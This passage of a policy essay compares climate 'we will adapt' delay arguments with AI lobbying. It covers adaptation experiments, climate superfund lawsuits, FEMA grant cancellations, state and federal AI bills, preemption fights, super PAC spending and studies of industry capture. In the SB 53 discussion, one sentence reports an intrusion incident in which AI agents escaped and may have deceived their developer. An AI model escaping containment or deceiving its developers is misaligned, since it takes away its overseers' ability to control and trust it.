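Some of the beliefs went with opposition to climate policy, and others with support. Rhodes and Kulin reported in DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* that about a third of respondents accepted whataboutism, and that these respondents were significantly less likely to support climate policies. People who wanted only voluntary measures, or who saw climate policy mainly as a threat to fairness, also supported it less. But most respondents were optimistic about technology,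 and the optimists were more likely to support climate policy, as were people who stressed individual responsibility.

These results suggest that an argument on a list of delay discourses does not necessarily reduce support. Confidence that engineers can protect a coast might resemble confidence in clean technology and accompany support for public spending on both, or it might equally resemble whataboutism. The survey followed the twelve discourses, so it did not treat "we will adapt" as a separate belief.

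The survey also can't establish cause and effect. In DeSmog, Rhodes and Kulin wrote that framing climate policy as a threat to social justice "significantly reduced support", but they measured beliefs and policy preferences at the same time. Someone who already dislikes carbon taxes, perhaps out of party loyalty, has a reason to find the argument about China convincing. To test whether an argument changes minds, researchers have to choose at random who hears it.

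A few studies have tested whether information about adaptation weakens support for emissions cuts, and most of their results suggest it doesn't. In New Zealand, Laurel Evans, Taciano Milfont and Judy Lawrence reported in 2014 that people who considered how their own area might adapt became more willing to cut emissions. In the United States, Amanda Carrico and colleagues found in 2015 that learning about adaptation did not generally reduce support for cuts. In 2016, Rachel Howell, Stuart Capstick and Lorraine Whitmarsh published an experiment in which 800 people in Britain each read one of four texts. The texts described either adaptation or emissions cuts, as a job for either individuals or the government. On average, people who read about adaptation and people who read about cuts had similar attitudes to cutting emissions afterwards.

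One likely explanation is that news of a sea wall may reassure people, by showing that protection is possible, and also alarm them, by showing that the danger is serious enough to require a wall. If the two effects are equally strong, the average response does not change. The British results give some support to this, because reactions depended on how worried people already were. Less worried readers seemed to engage more with adaptation, and more worried readers with emissions cuts.

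### What the experiments leave open

An average effect near zero does not rule out a politically important one. In an experiment with 400 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about plus or minus 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If opinion on a policy were evenly divided, a shift of that size would reduce support from 50% to about 44%, and the experiment could easily miss it.

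The British experiment also compared people who read about adaptation with people who read about emissions cuts, rather than with people who read neither text. The two groups would give similar results if neither text had any effect, but also if both had raised or lowered support equally.

A bigger problem is that the texts only gave people information about adapting. They did not make the argument that critics worry about, which Tillerson and the think tanks did make, that adaptation makes large emissions cuts unnecessary or a poor use of money. Learning that Rotterdam has a flood barrier is very different from hearing a chief executive say that flood barriers make it pointless to "just stop this". The experiments are therefore good evidence against the taboo on adaptation that Roger Pielke Jr. criticised, but weak evidence about how people respond to the argument that we should adapt instead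 of cutting emissions.

People in an experiment also read one text and answer questions within minutes, rather than hearing the same argument for years from politicians they trust. And they can say they support a carbon tax without having to pay one.

Most importantly, legislators rather than citizens vote on emissions bills. Coan and colleagues found that think tanks claimed more often that climate policies are harmful when members of Congress announced a bill and again shortly before a vote. The timing suggests they wanted to influence legislators, though it doesn't show that they succeeded. Those claims exceeded 40% of the total in the quarter when the House narrowly passed the 2009 bill, which later failed.

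Promising adaptation could also make it safer for a legislator to oppose emissions cuts, without changing anyone's view of climate policy. Suppose a senator already intends to vote against a carbon tax but has constituents who worry about floods. She may lose their votes if she denies that the seas are rising, but keep them if she promises a flood wall. Those constituents may still support the tax, so an experiment that measured only support for the tax would find no effect. What Wright and Mann accused the Australian government of doing is closer to this than to the reassurance that most experiments look for.

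A better experiment would give five groups statements from the same politician and vary only the argument. The first group would read about a new flood wall, the second that the country needs both flood walls and emissions cuts, and the third that it should build walls instead of cutting emissions. The fourth would read that cuts cost too much, with no mention of adaptation, and the fifth would read about something unrelated. The comparison between the third and fourth groups matters most, because it would show whether the adaptation argument affects support differently from another argument against cuts. The researchers would then ask people whether they support an emissions bill and whether they would vote for the politician after she opposed it, and ask again some weeks later.

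To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, such a study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 7,850 in all. Researchers could recruit that many citizens, but not that many American state legislators, because there are only about 7,400 of them and few would take part.

To study legislators, researchers could use decisions governments already make. Suppose a national programme scores towns' applications for flood defences and funds every town above a certain score. Towns just above and just below that score should be similar in most respects except the funding. If representatives of the funded towns later voted for fewer emissions cuts than representatives of the others, the defences would be the most likely reason. The researchers would need many towns, and voting districts small enough for one town's defences to matter. They could also record whether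 the representatives mentioned the defences when explaining their votes.

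## Did those who argued for climate adaptation back paying for it?

One test of whether people sincerely believe that societies should adapt to warming instead of cutting emissions much is whether they support paying for adaptation. Those who believe it want flood walls, drains and bed nets, and somebody has to pay for them. Someone who only wants to delay emissions cuts needs to promise protection but gains nothing from paying for it.

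The check doesn't suit someone who only forecasts that people will adapt, because they may expect households and firms to pay for it themselves, as oil companies did when they raised their own platforms. But Tillerson asked for more policy effort on adaptation, and Goklany listed programmes costing $34 billion a year, so both had public action in mind. A person can also want adaptation but object to a particular way of raising the money, as the fight over two American state laws shows.

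### Billing the fossil-fuel companies

In 2024 Vermont and then New York passed "climate superfund" laws, which make large fossil-fuel companies pay for adaptation. Legislators modelled them on the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste even if nobody proves them at fault. The states would spend the money on projects such as bigger storm drains, stronger roads, cooling for schools and moving sewage plants away from floods. Neither law limits future emissions. The terms below come from the Vermont General Assembly's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2025).

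| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that extracted fossil fuel or refined crude oil, if their products account for more than 1 billion tons of emissions | The same |
| Emissions counted | 1995 to 2024 | 2000 to 2024 |
| Total charge | Based on the cost of those emissions to the state and its residents, which the treasurer has yet to estimate | $75 billion |
| Payment | Within six months, or 20% then and eight yearly payments of 10% | By the end of 2028, or at least 8% then and the rest over up to 24 years |

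New York counts emissions from everything a company extracted or refined anywhere in the world, including fuel its customers burned. If a company's total is E billion tons, it owes $75 billion × (E − 1) / S, where S is the sum of E − 1 for all the companies that have to pay. If S were 300, a company with 16 billion tons would owe 5% of the $75 billion, or $3.75 billion.

The total stays at $75 billion however many companies pay. New York can't charge a company that has too little contact with the state, so the others have to cover its share. If the state couldn't charge companies accounting for 60 of the 300, the company in the example would owe about $4.7 billion for the same emissions. Vermont's formula seems to avoid this, because it compares each company's emissions with those from all the fossil fuels extracted or refined in the period. A company behind 2% of those emissions would pay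 2% of Vermont's costs. The legislature has moved the deadline for the state treasurer's estimate of these costs from January 2026 to January 2027.

Vermont's Senate passed its law by 26 votes to 3, according to pv magazine's *Vermont becomes first state with Climate Superfund Act* (2024). The Republican governor, Phil Scott, let it take effect without his signature. He worried about litigation costs, wanted to act with larger states, and thought $600,000 too little for a sound study of the damage, but none of these is an objection to adaptation.

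### The lawsuits

The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, sued Vermont on 30 December 2024. In February 2025 business groups including the Chamber sued New York, as did West Virginia, 21 other states and several coal and gas associations. In April President Trump issued an executive order naming both states' laws, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026) recounts. The Justice Department sued both states in May.

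Reason's *Lawsuit Challenges Vermont Climate Program* (2025) summarises the Chamber and the Institute's five objections to Vermont's law. They argued that the federal Clean Air Act already governs greenhouse gases, that the law penalises companies retroactively and arbitrarily, and that it targets producers based in other states. They also argued that the charge is an unconstitutional taking of property, and that it is an excessive fine because it ignores the people around the world who burned the fuel.

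The states that sued New York were more concerned about their own residents. Their *Amended Complaint West Virginia v James* (2026) accuses New York of planning to "wring funds from producers and consumers in other States" for projects such as a new sewer system in New York City. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Secures Major Legal Victory* adds that New York itself used fossil fuels and profited from them.

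The point about customers has some merit. A chemical company that dumped waste in a river caused the pollution itself, whereas an oil company sold a legal product that millions of people chose to burn. New York's legislators replied that climate science was well established by 2000 and that any reasonable company would have expected regulation. That answers the complaint that companies had no warning better than the complaint that charging them is unfair, because New York's drivers could have read the same science.

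The claim that consumers elsewhere would pay is weaker. The charge depends on past emissions, so selling another barrel of oil today would not increase it. A company that raised its prices would lose sales without reducing what it owed. Companies might still invest less if they expected New York to charge them again for later emissions.

On 31 August 2026, in *West Virginia v. James*, Brenda Sannes, the chief federal trial judge for northern New York, held that the Clean Air Act preempts, or overrides, the state's law. She relied on a 2021 appeals court decision dismissing New York City's claim for climate damages against five oil companies, including ExxonMobil. New York argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating emissions, but Sannes thought the charge too similar to the city's claim. A second federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, reached the same conclusion on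 23 September and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. Both judges also held that charging companies for foreign production would interfere with the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs.

New York also argued that the EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding undermined the claim that the Clean Air Act fully covered the subject. Sannes answered that preemption depends on the statute Congress passed, not on how the agency uses it. Her answer may be legally correct, but it means a company can invoke the Act against a state's charge even when the EPA declines to regulate.

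New York appealed against both rulings on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). The outcome may depend on a related Supreme Court case, heard on 5 October, about a Colorado county's claim for climate damages against oil companies. The court had not yet ruled on 20 November, according to Andrée, Christensen and Paul's *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026) reported that Vermont's law remained in effect in late September while its own case was pending.

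These suits are weak evidence of what the companies think about adaptation. Almost any company would fight a bill for billions of dollars, even if it wanted sea walls. The judges decided which government may impose such a charge and did not rule on whether the walls were worth building. A company that objected only to this method of funding could support another, such as a federal charge or a general tax for flood defences, and that support would be much better evidence of what it wants.

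Legislators in other states expect to face the costs whoever wins. Athena Hollins, who introduced a similar bill in Minnesota, told Mother Jones in *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026) that her state could face $20 billion or more in climate-related costs by 2040. Taxpayers or the people whose houses flood will have to pay those costs if the companies don't.

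### The cancelled federal grants

Federal grants are a better test because they come from general revenue rather than charges on companies. The main programme, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), helps states and towns pay for protection before a disaster. FEMA calls this "hazard mitigation", but in climate policy it counts as adaptation. Grist's *Federal program that helps cities prep for disaster stays frozen* (2026) puts BRIC's grants at $4.5 billion and lists projects including wildfire protection in Washington State, storm shelters in Oklahoma and sewers in Detroit.

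In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, calling it "wasteful and ineffective". The decision halted about $3.6 billion and affected nearly 700 projects, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026). One was a flood control system for Central, Louisiana, where heavy rain in 2016 had devastated 60% of the buildings. Two-thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for Trump, so the administration doesn't seem to have been punishing its opponents.

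A coalition of mostly Democratic-led states sued on 16 July 2025. FEMA told the court that it had not ended the programme and was still deciding whether to end or revise it. Judge Richard Stearns rejected that argument on 11 December and ordered FEMA to reverse the termination. The order was limited. NJ Spotlight News' *Will NJ towns get disputed federal funds to prep for weather disasters?* (2025) reports that the states had not asked him to make FEMA award any particular grant or to stop it from replacing BRIC with another programme. FEMA took no visible action for two months and let its deadline to appeal pass. The states went back to court, and in March 2026 Stearns ordered the agency to make the money available.

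On 25 March FEMA invited applications for $1 billion, covering two fiscal years. Its acting head, Karen Evans, said that such projects "save lives and reduce the cost of future disasters" when done correctly. But the new rules ended grants for planning, and FEMA had withdrawn the previous year's offer, so states had to apply again. Money from older awards was also slow to reach towns. A few days before the relaunch, North Carolina's justice department said none of it had arrived, according to WHQR's *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate resiliency* (2026). Hickory was still waiting for millions of dollars to protect a wastewater plant from floods.

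In October, a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), described a review by Congress's auditors, who reportedly found that FEMA had gone 11 months without making an award and took seven to nine months to review applications. Long reviews would partly support FEMA's complaint that BRIC had become too bureaucratic, but that is a reason to shorten the reviews rather than to stop 700 projects.

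In July 2025 the EPA argued that its 2009 endangerment finding was flawed, partly because it had ignored people's ability to adapt. In April the Trump administration had cancelled the main federal programme that helped people adapt, and in May it had sued two states that were trying to raise adaptation money from companies. If the administration had been counting on adaptation, it would have had reason to keep at least one of these sources of money.

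Still, this administration is not a clear advocate of adaptation, since the EPA later dropped the argument and Chris Wright only implied that people would adapt. Its record counts against the EPA's argument more than against anyone's long-held view.

### Opponents of climate rules who paid for protection

In his first term, Trump rejected an international commitment on emissions but approved money for flood defences. He signed the law that created BRIC in 2018, about 16 months after announcing that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Most of BRIC's later funding came from the 2021 infrastructure law, which 19 Republican senators voted for. That law also paid for roads, railways and broadband, so a vote for it is weak evidence that a senator supported BRIC. Republican as well as Democratic lawmakers objected when FEMA cancelled the programme, which is better evidence of support.

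Florida is the clearest example of a state paying for adaptation while playing down climate change as a reason to change its energy supply. In 2021 its Republican-led legislature set up Resilient Florida, a state grant programme to protect communities from flooding and rising seas. In 2024 Governor Ron DeSantis, who had backed the programme, signed a law that removed most references to climate change from the state's energy policy.

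Several of the states that sued New York also had an interest in federal grants. BRIC had paid for storm shelters in Oklahoma, and Louisiana stood to lose the flood works at Central. Kentucky's Republican attorney general joined the suit against New York's law, while its Democratic governor joined the suit to save BRIC. A state can want protection and still object to New York charging an energy industry that employs its residents.

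Think tanks don't vote on budgets, so the evidence about them is mostly what they recommended. Goklany didn't say in his study who should pay for adaptation, so the study is consistent both with wanting to fund it and with hoping the subject would go no further.

### Other reasons not to pay

The administration's treatment of BRIC also fits a general dislike of federal spending. FEMA had stopped approving new projects to prevent disaster damage, and the homeland security secretary had to sign off on every expense above $100,000. The agency was slow even to reimburse towns for rebuilding after disasters, which Congress requires it to do. Trump has considered abolishing FEMA. Officials with these priorities would have cut BRIC whether or not anyone had proposed adaptation as an alternative to emissions cuts.

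They also disliked the programme's association with climate policy. A FEMA spokesperson said that the Biden administration had used BRIC as a "green new deal slush fund". The relaunched version emphasises infrastructure, which suggests that the Trump administration may accept flood defences if they are not presented as climate policy. But it reopened the programme only after two court orders, so the relaunch is poor evidence of what it would have chosen to do.

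A more principled objection is that each place should pay for its own protection. A taxpayer in Wyoming can reasonably ask why she should help build a sea wall in New Jersey. Someone who holds this view can consistently oppose both BRIC and New York's charge on oil companies. But poor towns may be unable to pay, and would then be left with damage caused partly by other people's emissions. The view also implies support for local taxes and bonds for flood defences, so a person's votes on those would show whether she means it.

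A sincere dislike of public spending explains why someone might not pay for adaptation, but it doesn't support the argument that adaptation makes emissions cuts unnecessary. In the example with damage of 100, an emissions cut was worth 30 if people built walls and 50 if they didn't, so rejecting a cut that costs 40 makes sense only if somebody builds the walls. A legislator who votes against both the cut and the walls leaves her constituents with the full damage of 100.

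## Did those who argued for regulating AI uses back laws on uses?

Someone who wants governments to regulate uses of AI instead of models should support laws on uses and money to enforce them, just as an advocate of climate adaptation should support spending on flood walls. Opposing a single law on uses is weak evidence of inconsistency. Matt Perault argued for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that existing law already covers most harmful uses, so he could consistently oppose a new law against AI fraud while wanting prosecutors to have the staff to enforce existing fraud law. A company may also support the aim of a law but think the bill is badly drafted. Opposing every proposed law on uses would be much harder to reconcile with the argument for regulating uses.

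The test fits a16z and the trade groups that argued for regulating uses. It fits less well for Anthropic, which has supported rules for developers, and for the Trump administration, which has mostly wanted fewer rules of any kind. Their records still matter because both affected which laws on uses survived.

### What Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress for

In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z asks Congress to state that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws apply when someone uses AI. The firm also wants the Justice Department and other agencies to look for gaps in those laws, and wants Congress to give the agencies the "budget, headcount, and technical expertise" to bring cases.

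The roadmap also proposes specific rules for children. Those under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services, and parents of older children could set time limits and privacy controls. Chatbots would have to tell minors that they are not human and not licensed therapists, and companies would need a procedure for users who talk about suicide. But the only state bill on children that the roadmap mentions is one that Governor Newsom of California vetoed. a16z calls the bill "misguided" because it would have severely limited minors' access to AI. It is reasonable to want parental controls without a near-ban, but this is still opposition to a law on uses.

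The case for relying on existing law depends on someone enforcing it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration halted, dropped or withdrew enforcement in hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing. It also reports that the administration stopped investigating whether Meta had misused people's financial data for advertising. Most of these cases were probably not about AI, but the same agencies would have to prosecute AI fraud and discrimination. a16z's general request for enforcement money was easy to make, and support for a particular spending bill would show more about its priorities.

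### State laws on uses

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk decisions came closest to what advocates of use-based regulation describe. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required the companies using them to guard against discrimination. It also put some duties on developers, so it was not purely use-based. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

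The law never took effect in its original form. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies on notifying people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

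An advocate of use-based regulation could defend this outcome by pointing out that civil rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring, whether or not an employer uses AI. That defence would be stronger if the federal government were enforcing civil rights law against AI systems instead of suing a state that had tried to do so.

The administration opposed a Utah bill that combined both kinds of rule. HB 286 would have made large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents. It would also have required a child-protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared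 a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

If the White House had objected only to the duties on developers, it could have asked Utah to drop the safety plan and keep the part about children. In an executive order on state AI laws two months earlier, President Trump had told officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws.

In 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also describes the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that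 CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the saving depends on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The complaint about fragmentation applies to rules on uses as much as to rules on models. At a panel on 1 December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, cited state laws that require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so. These laws create a real difficulty for a company operating in 50 states, and they are laws on uses. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, said that states should keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This division is close to the one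 a16z proposes.

### Laws on models

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, a much narrower bill that relies mainly on disclosure and became law in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about each one. Developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

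The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Amendments removed the requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the stricter tier of rules from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that tier. The amendments also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under these definitions, because it injured nobody, unless the agents' escape counted as deceiving their developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

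Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes, which were published only days before the committee's analysis. The California chamber had said it preferred regulation of high-risk applications, so its position on SB 53 was consistent. But SB 53 set no technical standards for the models and mostly required companies to describe what they were doing, so the objection looks weaker than it did against SB 1047.

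In its roadmap, a16z accepts some disclosure by developers, which is more than Perault asked for in 2025. Most of the disclosures it lists match those in SB 53's basic report.

| Disclosure | Who must make it under SB 53 | In a16z's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Terms or restrictions on use | All frontier developers | Yes |
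| Period covered by the training data | Nobody | Yes |
| Serious safety incidents | All frontier developers, to the state | No |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Large frontier developers | No |
| Role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | No |

These disclosures would help a customer choose a model but would not help a government judge whether it was dangerous. To find that out, a16z suggests that a federal office could test whether AI helps people carry out biological or nuclear attacks, or can evade human control. This goes beyond regulating uses, though a16z doesn't say what a developer would have to do if its model failed the tests. The firm also writes that AI creates no new risk in cyberattacks because it strengthens both attackers and defenders. That doesn't follow, because one side may gain more than the other.

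New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also put duties on developers of powerful models. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

OpenAI and Anthropic both called for national rules that September, which is evidence that not all of the industry opposed model-based regulation. But a national law can either add new duties or replace stricter ones that states have already imposed, so the strength of this evidence depends partly on how the law would affect state laws.

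### Would preemption have removed rules on uses?

An advocate of use-based regulation can support a federal law that preempts state rules for building models, as a16z does. The firm's roadmap would let states enforce laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health. Most federal proposals since 2025 would preempt more state law than a16z's roadmap would.

| Measure | State laws it would affect | Would it reach rules on uses? | Status in December 2026 |
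|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | Yes | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | Yes | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Laws that conflict with federal rules, such as Colorado's | Yes | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Mostly not | Trahan is rewriting it |

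The House version of the moratorium covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its law on AI in hiring and lending. It exempted some laws, including those that treat AI like any other technology. A state could still have prosecuted fraud under its ordinary fraud law, but it couldn't have enforced most rules written specifically for AI. The moratorium would have suited someone who thinks existing law is enough, but not someone who wants new laws on AI uses.

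Trump's executive order set up a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with onerous AI laws. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Depending on what Congress included, that standard could also replace state rules on AI uses. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC objects that only Congress, not the president or an agency, can override state law in this way.

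In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze in a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state measures.

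The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, mostly follows the division that a16z describes. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the bill's three areas, but they could still regulate companies that deploy AI and people who use it, and make rules to protect minors. The lawmakers' warning still applies to some extent, because the company that offers a chatbot has often built the model behind it and could argue in court that a state rule about suicidal users is really a duty on a developer.

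The narrower version also came after the broad one was rejected almost unanimously, so its supporters may prefer it or may have settled for what can pass. A company's position on the 2025 moratorium is better evidence of what it wanted, because it could still hope then to get rid of both kinds of state law.

The November elections made broad preemption less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models.

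### Campaign money

Both sides spent heavily on those elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports faster deployment of AI and opposes rules that differ between states. It says it raised $125 million in the second half of that year. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists its largest donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and a16z's two founders, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Birhane and colleagues name Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as a founder of such a group alongside Brockman and a16z, but he isn't on HR NEWS's list.

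Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stricter regulation. Its backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which reports CNBC's count from filings up to 20 October.

| | Leading the Future | Groups wanting stronger safeguards |
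|---|---|---|
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (Public First's own figure) |
| Primaries, in filings to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election, in filings to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| On Alex Bores | About $8 million against | About $15 million for |

The amounts in the filings add up to $73 million, but the same report gives a total of about $78.5 million, so these figures are approximate. By either total, the side that wanted stricter rules spent at least as much as its opponents.

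The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June, 35% to 39%, even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Leading the Future's opposition to him fits the argument for regulating uses, because his law puts duties on developers. But its objection to differing state rules would also apply to a state law on deepfakes. Many of the candidates it backed had little record on AI, so its donations to them are weak evidence of which laws its donors would accept. Money for a legislator who wrote a state law against AI fraud would have been much better evidence.

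Public First, the network that wanted rules on models, helped elect Wiener. It also helped elect Manny Rutinel, who is known as an architect of Colorado's law on AI uses.

Leading the Future did well in safe seats and badly in close ones. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races not yet called, compared with ten of Public First's 17. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network's largest general election spending, more than $4.1 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of the spending for the Intercept, found a change of tactics in response to public hostility to AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises that analysis and says that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct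 spending went to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny also says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

Brockman gave the money personally, so his donations are weak evidence of OpenAI's policy. In September, the month OpenAI called for national rules, he backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

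### Studies of industry influence

Researchers have tried to trace how companies' arguments reach lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Working alone, she sorted statements into themes and found three ideas that technology company witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that light regulation is the American way.

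At one hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning "rules to govern the deployment of AI in specific use cases" rather than rules for the technology itself (see the third theme). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models.

Leach's evidence that senators took these ideas from industry is weak. She quotes Senator Cory Booker and a witness from the chipmaker Nvidia both using the image of a genie out of its bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the witness at the third. She also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the ten from the technology industry were either just under half of the total or a clear majority.

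Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public, and searched for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms range from lobbying to exaggerating what a technology can do. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection researchers had made of articles about capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

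Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they settled the final labels by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of articles. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. The articles they studied predate the fights over the moratorium and SB 53.

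Public comments to federal agencies give less support to the idea of capture. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have cited more sources than the others did.

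Tran and colleagues say this conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic. a16z makes such a call in its roadmap, asking that any new law on AI harms rest on evidence of AI's marginal risk. But a company describing its own product may have less to cite than a professor reviewing a field. Businesses may also rely on their trade associations to cite evidence, and the associations' comments contained about 1.7 times as many sources. The researchers didn't examine what each citation was for or whether it changed an agency's decision, and many of the proceedings have not yet produced a rule.

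## How far the climate comparison applies to AI

Researchers who study AI lobbying often compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies. Tran and colleagues summarise work arguing that AI firms also try to shape research, by controlling the data and computing power that researchers need and by funding academic projects and events. But companies can use similar methods without having an equally bad case. "We will adapt" delayed action on emissions. Whether it can delay action on AI depends on who would pay for restrictions, who would be harmed without them, and how much people know about the danger.

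### Baum's warning

The comparison predates ChatGPT. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) warned that people could exploit doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans), as others had with doubt about tobacco's harms and global warming. He defined politicised scepticism as doubt expressed publicly for some purpose other than improving understanding.

In 2018 Seth Baum found only hints that people were using doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. Some AI researchers seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, because earlier hype had ended in funding cuts. Executives at Facebook and Google's parent company had voiced doubts, but nobody was running advertising campaigns to spread them. Of 45 projects to build general AI, only two dismissed concern about its risks.

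Baum expected the tactic to work well if companies adopted it. Many of the people best placed to judge the danger work for firms that regulation would restrict, and nobody can settle the question by testing the machine, because it doesn't exist. He also suggested that companies might instead talk up the danger, to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

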